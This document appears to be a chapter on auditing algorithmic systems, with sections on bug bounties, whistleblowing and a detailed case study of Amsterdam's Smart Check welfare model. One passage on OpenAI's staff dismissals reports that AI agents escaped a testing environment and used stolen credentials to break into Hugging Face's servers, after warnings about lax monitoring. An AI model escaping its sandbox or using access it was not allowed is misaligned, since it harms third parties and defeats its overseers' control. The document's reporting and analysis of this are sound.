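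Researchers in a bounty may never be allowed to publish. In *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, a report for the Algorithmic Justice League, Kenway, François and colleagues found that target companies typically have the right to keep findings private. Those companies also pay the platforms that run bounties, and the platforms tend to favour them. The report recommends guaranteeing some form of public disclosure, according to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022). Researchers should get that guarantee, including a disclosure date, in writing before they start work.

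Outside researchers face legal risks, because testing a product in ways its owner did not intend can breach the terms of service or, in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Buolamwini and Gebru used only the access that any software developer could get. A researcher whose test needs hundreds of fake applicant accounts cannot do the same, so Kenway and colleagues call for stronger protection. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues propose a fuller scheme, with standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that protect researchers from legal action, and a way to pass one report to every company whose system may share the flaw.

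Companies have adopted parts of this. By 2022 Google and Facebook were paying for reports of data abuse, and Rockstar Games was paying for reports of errors in the software that flags players for cheating. OpenAI ran a contest for feedback on harmful ChatGPT answers. These programmes give people somewhere to send a report, but that doesn't commit the companies to repairing the fault or letting people publish it. In 2026 OpenAI went further by inviting METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate a serious incident, and METR published a detailed report. But OpenAI still chose the investigator, and a researcher it had not invited would have had no right to the same evidence.

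### Why companies leave reports unanswered

Kenway and colleagues write that organisations need "digestive systems" to prioritise, assess and act on reports of harm. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), Deng, Shen and colleagues asked 12 people at nine technology companies what gets in the way of doing this. All 12 had involved users in looking for harmful behaviour in AI products.

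- **Managers want numbers.** All 12 needed clear figures to persuade leaders and colleagues. One had "a complex story" instead of a percentage, and a product manager called this "distracting and counterproductive".
- **Averages hide the important reports.** A team may discard a crowd worker who always disagrees with the others, but that person may be the only one to recognise an insult.
- **Some users count for more.** Eight said companies put certain users' complaints first. One said that a group from a major research institute would take priority over a single user from a community college.
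- **Publicity worries them.** Six feared damage to the company's reputation. At one company, users had looked for the worst possible output and posted it on social media instead of reporting it.

One participant said that data scientists would not approve a study of a marginalised community without large-scale evidence of a problem, but the company had no such evidence because it had never counted those people as users.

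Users' own words can be more persuasive than numbers. Five participants collected them to win over colleagues, and one said that bad experiences moved business owners more than graphs did. The finding about the chatbot therefore includes the transcripts as well as a failure rate.

Deng and colleagues also suggest a way to reduce the fear of publicity. Users would report problems privately and could publish them only if the company missed a deadline for fixing them.

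The interviews are four years old, and all the participants were in the United States. They also cared about the problem, so less committed companies may well do worse. More recent interviews by Boufaied and colleagues are consistent with this, since most of those developers and managers dropped fairness when it competed with other goals.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Employees often know about a fault before outsiders do, but they can lose their jobs for reporting it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR investigated this incident.

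OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the dispute became public in October. The two sides disagree about the reason.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It calls this a breach of trust and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not publicly specify what the researchers had done.

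The researchers say the company put its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers fear that the company's messages about their dismissal have discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

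Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones. It found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. People use disappearing messages both to hide leaks and to keep ordinary conversations private, so the finding fits either account. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

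On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked what the three people OpenAI had dismissed had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked him to promise that OpenAI would not fire people for sharing safety information. Citing *The New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the breach that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

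The public evidence does not establish why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. A company may have a genuine reason to enforce its confidentiality rules and still frighten other employees by doing so, especially if it won't explain what the rules forbade. Before an audit begins, a company should therefore state in writing what staff may tell the auditor and how. Someone outside the management chain should judge any alleged breach.

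Whistleblower laws may not protect people who report problems with AI systems. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the state's AI safety law narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer at a hiring-tool vendor who discovers discrimination should get legal advice before assuming that such a law covers her.

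### What affected people can obtain

Repairing a system helps future applicants but may do nothing for the people it has already harmed. Amazon's decision to drop its hiring algorithm gave no one a job, and fines under New York City's audit law go to the city.

The welfare office could do more, because its program's errors leave a record. The office checked 2,000 claims by hand and found that the program had wrongly flagged 140. It can pay those claimants the money it withheld, cover late fees on their rent and correct their files. It should then look for the same error among the claims it did not check. The people the chatbot discouraged are harder to help, since they never applied and the office may not know who they are. The office could publish a notice in the languages they use and, if the law allows, accept backdated claims.

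A statistical finding often doesn't show which individuals lost out. The retailer's tool passed 84 of 400 women, and 120 would have passed at the men's rate. If unfair scoring caused the whole gap, 36 women missed an interview because of it, but nobody can tell which of the 316 rejected women they were. The retailer could have people review all 316 applications, if it still has them, or invite those applicants to apply again.

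Courts can go further, but only if the applicant sues and wins. Under Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination, a court can order an employer to hire someone it unlawfully rejected and to pay lost wages. It can award damages for distress only if the discrimination was intentional, which is hard to prove when a program made the decision. A published audit gives the applicant evidence, but she also needs to know that the tool scored her. The retailer should tell her this in the rejection letter, give the main reasons and name a person who can change the decision.

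### Publishing in full or in part

Full publication lets outsiders check a finding, but it can expose the people it is meant to protect. If a report says that the program wrongly flagged all three sign-language users in one district, their neighbours may work out whose payments stopped. Repairs can also harm privacy. After *Gender Shades*, IBM built a more varied set of face images from Flickr photographs, without the consent of the people in them.

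Companies have their own reasons for secrecy. One practitioner whom Deng and colleagues interviewed worried about revealing too much to competitors and said, "There are always things we can't get and things we can't share."

| Reason for secrecy | What the report could withhold | What it should still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Full transcripts, and exact figures for very small groups | Figures for larger groups, and examples that applicants have agreed to share |
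| Security | Instructions for evading a fraud check, until the repair is finished | What the fault does, and when the details will follow |
| Trade secrets | Source code and model weights | The method, the number of people tested and the results for each group |

The trade-secret argument against disclosure is weakest for audit results. Publishing a hiring tool's impact ratios gives applicants evidence they can use to challenge it, without letting competitors rebuild it. The pymetrics contract made roughly this distinction between results and the tool's inner workings.

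The company should not decide alone what to withhold. The auditor can give the complete report to a regulator or, for the chatbot, to the housing committee, under a duty of confidentiality. The public version should mark and explain every omission, so that an applicant or journalist can ask for the missing part.

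## Three methods in one case: Amsterdam's welfare screening

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a program to help decide which welfare applications city staff should investigate. Over the next four years, the city tested the program for bias, consulted experts and asked benefit recipients for advice. It stopped the project in November 2023, after a pilot on real applicants. Journalists also examined the program, so there is a public record of how community review, fairness testing and expert scrutiny worked on the same system.

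### What the city wanted

Caseworkers in Amsterdam review every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. These investigations can delay payments. More than half find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the main account of the case.

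The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, flag fewer people than caseworkers did, be right more often and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess. In its documents, the city predicted that the program would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

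Officials in Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over a scandal involving an algorithm, in which it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

### How Smart Check scored an application

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including a person's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff could see what raised a person's score. If the score was above 0.56, the program labelled the application "investigation-worthy".

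A flag did not lead to automatic rejection. One employee would check whether the flag was justified, a second would investigate and a third would make the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had wrongly labelled one ethnic group more often than others, the model could learn to do the same. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, warned about this kind of historical bias. The city also admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation.

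The other problem was that people under investigation are not typical applicants. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis of the model by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, found that over half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy". Caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the beneficiary population.

### Which group the first model treated worse

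The city tried the first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first model:

| Metric | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
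| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |

Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the model was 1.7 times as likely to flag non-Dutch people as Dutch people. But its flags were more likely to be wrong when the applicant was Dutch, so someone who looked only at the false discovery rate would have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people.

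The city chose the last metric in the table, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. Officials reasoned that an unjustified investigation harms people, so every group should bear an equal share of that harm. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its overall effect on vulnerable groups.

That reasoning is defensible, but the metric understates the gap in false positive rates. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that needed no investigation. The published figures imply that 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. Because of this difference, a 1.7-fold gap in false positive rates becomes a 1.3-fold gap in false positive shares. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.70 per cent, matching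 the Dutch one, a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, against 26 per cent for a Dutch applicant. If staff had labelled non-Dutch people "investigation-worthy" too readily, the true gap would have been wider.

The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city compared these results with its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

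### Reweighting the training data

The team then tried to correct the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose 40 of 100 people with a Western nationality are labelled investigation-worthy, and 60 of 100 with a non-Western nationality. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83 gives 50 in both groups. Counting the remaining 60 Western cases as 0.83 each and the remaining 40 non-Western cases as 1.25 makes those equal too. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so the model is less likely to use other inputs as a substitute for it.

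The gap between people with Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, said the project could continue "because it was fair".

But the city had corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. Lighthouse Reports later found that full-time parents had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that reweighting widened this gap. After the story appeared, the city said its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew after reweighting. A more accurate model can sometimes reduce several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the point when it calls this kind of trade-off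 mathematically guaranteed.

### What the Participation Council and the experts advised

The Participation Council advised the city on welfare and had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021, explaining the model's purpose, data, inputs and bias analysis. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member who had helped found a group for women on welfare, recalled that "everyone was against it".

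After two more meetings, the Participation Council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), an account published on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, lists the council's three objections: inputs such as year of birth were discriminatory, the use of personal data was out of proportion to the few irregularities it would find, and the city used algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 per cent.

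The developers removed age and other inputs that might introduce bias, but continued with the project. De Koning doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported it, because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system and members feared another scandal. That fear was reasonable so soon after the last one. The objection about proportionality did not depend on emotion or on how well the model worked, and the developers could not answer it by removing inputs.

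Most of the official advisers were more favourable. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate and researcher who had informally advised the city for nearly two years, disagreed. He warned that reweighting by nationality could leave bias against women with a migration background, and that correcting that could still leave bias against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. In early November 2023 he advised the city to stop. He argued that the program unavoidably risked automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify the risk.

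Both the Participation Council and de Zwart questioned whether the program should exist, which the bias tests could not settle.

### The pilot

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Sources differ on when it ran. Lighthouse Reports gives June to August 2023, Openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August, and the Algorithm Register gives April to July.

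The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Dutch nationals were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations mostly rose, and the chance of finding an application that needed investigating was about the same as under the old process.

The city's account is more positive. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The public accounts cannot settle this disagreement, partly because they also differ on how the pilot worked. The Pulitzer Center story describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer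 compare the two. If so, any claim about which did better relies on caseworker figures from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

### Why the results may have reversed

Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but that can't easily explain the change for women. The team did not reweight by gender, and the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often than women in tests before the pilot, so something else probably changed as well.

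First, the applicants had changed. The team chose its correction after seeing results for people who had applied at least a year before the pilot. The pilot's applicants could have had different assets, addresses and histories of claiming benefits, so a correction that suited the earlier group may not have suited them.

The high proportion of investigation-worthy cases in the training data could also have made the scores too high. Suppose half of the training cases were investigation-worthy but only 7 per cent of new applications were, and nothing else differed. An application with a score of 0.56 would then have only about a 9 per cent chance of being investigation-worthy. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, and that raising it would easily have reduced the number of wrong flags. It found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

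Staff may also have applied the label differently. The number of wrong flags depends on which flags investigators count as justified, so a change in their standards could alter the measured bias even if the model stayed the same.

Finally, some of the reversal could be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of men and 12.2 per cent of women, a relative difference of 22 per cent. The p-value would be about 0.16, so chance could easily explain the gap. With rates of 20 and 24.4 per cent, the relative difference would be the same but the p-value would be about 0.03. The 22 per cent figure is therefore hard to interpret without the underlying counts. De Koning wanted about 12 more months of testing, which would have roughly halved the margin of error if applications had continued at the same pace.

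### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs (a member of the city's executive), told the elected city council he was stopping the pilot because the city could not be certain that it would prevent unintended discrimination. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing a program that showed "enormous bias". The council agreed with his decision in April 2024.

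No pilot could have provided certainty. Even if the model had wrongly flagged exactly 10 per cent of both men and women, an equivalence test on 1,600 applications could only have ruled out gaps larger than about 2.5 percentage points. The city would have needed to decide beforehand how large a gap it would accept.

The local court of audit, which independently examines the city's work, had raised this issue only weeks earlier. It recommended that the city's executive itself make the decisions about whether algorithms are fair, and discuss with the city council how much certainty about bias to require. The executive accepted the advice in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), which does not mention Smart Check, and planned the discussion for the first half of 2024. Groot Wassink therefore had to judge the pilot before the city had settled on a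 standard. Stopping was still reasonable, since more testing would have exposed more applicants to investigations that might be discriminatory.

The city estimated the cost of the project at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### How journalists checked the results

In early 2023, Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for its code and documents under public records law. The city supplied them immediately, whereas in earlier investigations Lighthouse Reports had fought for months or years to get such material. Amsterdam was confident at the time that its system was fair, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

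The journalists received several versions of the model, so they could invent applicants and see how the model scored them. To measure bias they also needed outcomes for real applicants, but European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records. They therefore wrote the tests and sent them to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. For each group, the totals showed how many people the model had rightly or wrongly flagged, and how many it had rightly or wrongly not flagged.

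The totals covered gender, three age limits, Dutch and Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood. The journalists had them for the training and test data, the pre-pilot trial and the pilot, and for the model before and after reweighting. The totals were enough to confirm the city's main findings and to discover the bias against parents.

This arrangement protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city they were examining not to send wrong or invented numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. But the city could not recreate its original split between training and test data. The figures it sent for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same.

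The journalists also couldn't use totals for one characteristic at a time to test de Zwart's warning about migrant women, who belong to two of the groups. They would have needed separate totals for each combination, and some of the combined groups might have been too small for a reliable result. A body with a legal right to see the records, such as a regulator, could deal with both problems by running the published code itself and adding tests for combined groups.

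### Who could make the city answer

The four accountability questions have different answers for each kind of check.

| Check | Who could demand an answer? | On what evidence? | From whom? | With what consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation Council | Its members | A presentation and discussion with staff | The project team | The team removed some inputs, but the advice to stop was not binding |
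| City's bias tests | The alderman, who answered in turn to the city council | Error rates for each group | The project team | The alderman ended the project |
| Expert advice | The experts, if the city chose to involve them | City documents and bias analyses | The project team | None that the experts could impose |
| Journalists' audit | Journalists and their readers | Code, models and totals from the city | City officials | Publicity, after the project had ended |

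The Participation Council represented the people with the most to lose, but it could only advise. It stopped taking part after about six months, and the city abolished it in 2024. Openresearch.amsterdam describes citizen participation as crucial to the development phase and notes that the city council's concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. This is a fair account of the inputs to the project, but the project continued for 20 months after the Participation Council advised against it. In explaining his decision, Groot Wassink cited the risk of bias, not the objection to using such a program at all.

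The bias tests had the greatest effect because their results reached Groot Wassink, who could end the project and had to defend it in public. He said that some political parties would have been right to criticise him if he had continued. Yet the city council learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, when officials were about to start the pilot and had already chosen the fairness metric and which groups to correct for. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing councillors rather than asking them to decide. She considers questions such as "What is bias?" political and thinks no checklist can settle them.

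De Zwart's position was weaker than it might appear from the table. The alderman acted within weeks of his advice, but the pilot results arrived around the same time, so it isn't clear how much difference the advice made.

### Back to the caseworkers

After Smart Check ended, Amsterdam went back to its old process, which the city's analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the program, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated, and added that the Participation Council had always said so. She would have preferred the city to tackle the cost of living, the paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants.

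Bodaar ruled out using AI again to assess welfare applicants. De Zwart suggested using an algorithm instead to find people who are entitled to benefits but do not apply. That algorithm would need its own checks, but a mistake would be less likely to start an investigation of someone who had done nothing wrong.

The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, Groot Wassink wrote that nobody can fully prevent bias because everyone has it. He proposed a pilot that would add random checks to those based on suspicion. Random checks would scrutinise some people without any reason to suspect them, but would also show how often mistakes occur among people nobody suspected.
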